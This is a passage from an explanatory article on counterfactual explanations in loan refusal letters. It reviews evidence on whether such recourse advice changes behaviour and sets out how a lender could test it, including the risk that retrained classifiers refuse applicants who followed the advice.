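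Reason codes can also leave out the direction of a change. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 who could get approved by lowering her income by at least $581, but not by raising it. If her letter mentioned income, she would naturally try to earn more. A counterfactual would give her the right direction, though she might reasonably object to the model instead of following the advice.

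### What happens with real decisions

No published study appears to have given counterfactuals to people after a real refusal and followed them to see whether they made the changes, reapplied and succeeded. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of feedback or simulated results.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans. Some received messages telling them they could look up their FICO score, a widely used US credit score. These messages reduced late payments and raised borrowers' scores. Personal information about creditworthiness can therefore change what people do with real money. But the study did not test counterfactual explanations, and the borrowers were not trying to reverse a refusal.

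In education, *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) asked 114 participants to judge explanations of whether simulated students would pass a course, and to choose what a student should do next. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that the actions participants chose after seeing explanations contrasting one outcome with another raised performance by 28% on average. That figure comes from changing the simulated students' behaviour in the data, so it assumes that a student told to study more regularly would do so.

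A lender could run the missing experiment by adding one counterfactual, or several, to a random selection of its refusal letters. It would have to follow everyone, including people who never reapply. If it compared only those who reapplied, a format could look better only because it discouraged the people with the hardest changes to make. The lender would also have to record whether it retrained its classifier in the meantime. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow their recommendations, the data change, and a classifier retrained on those data may refuse people who did as they were told.
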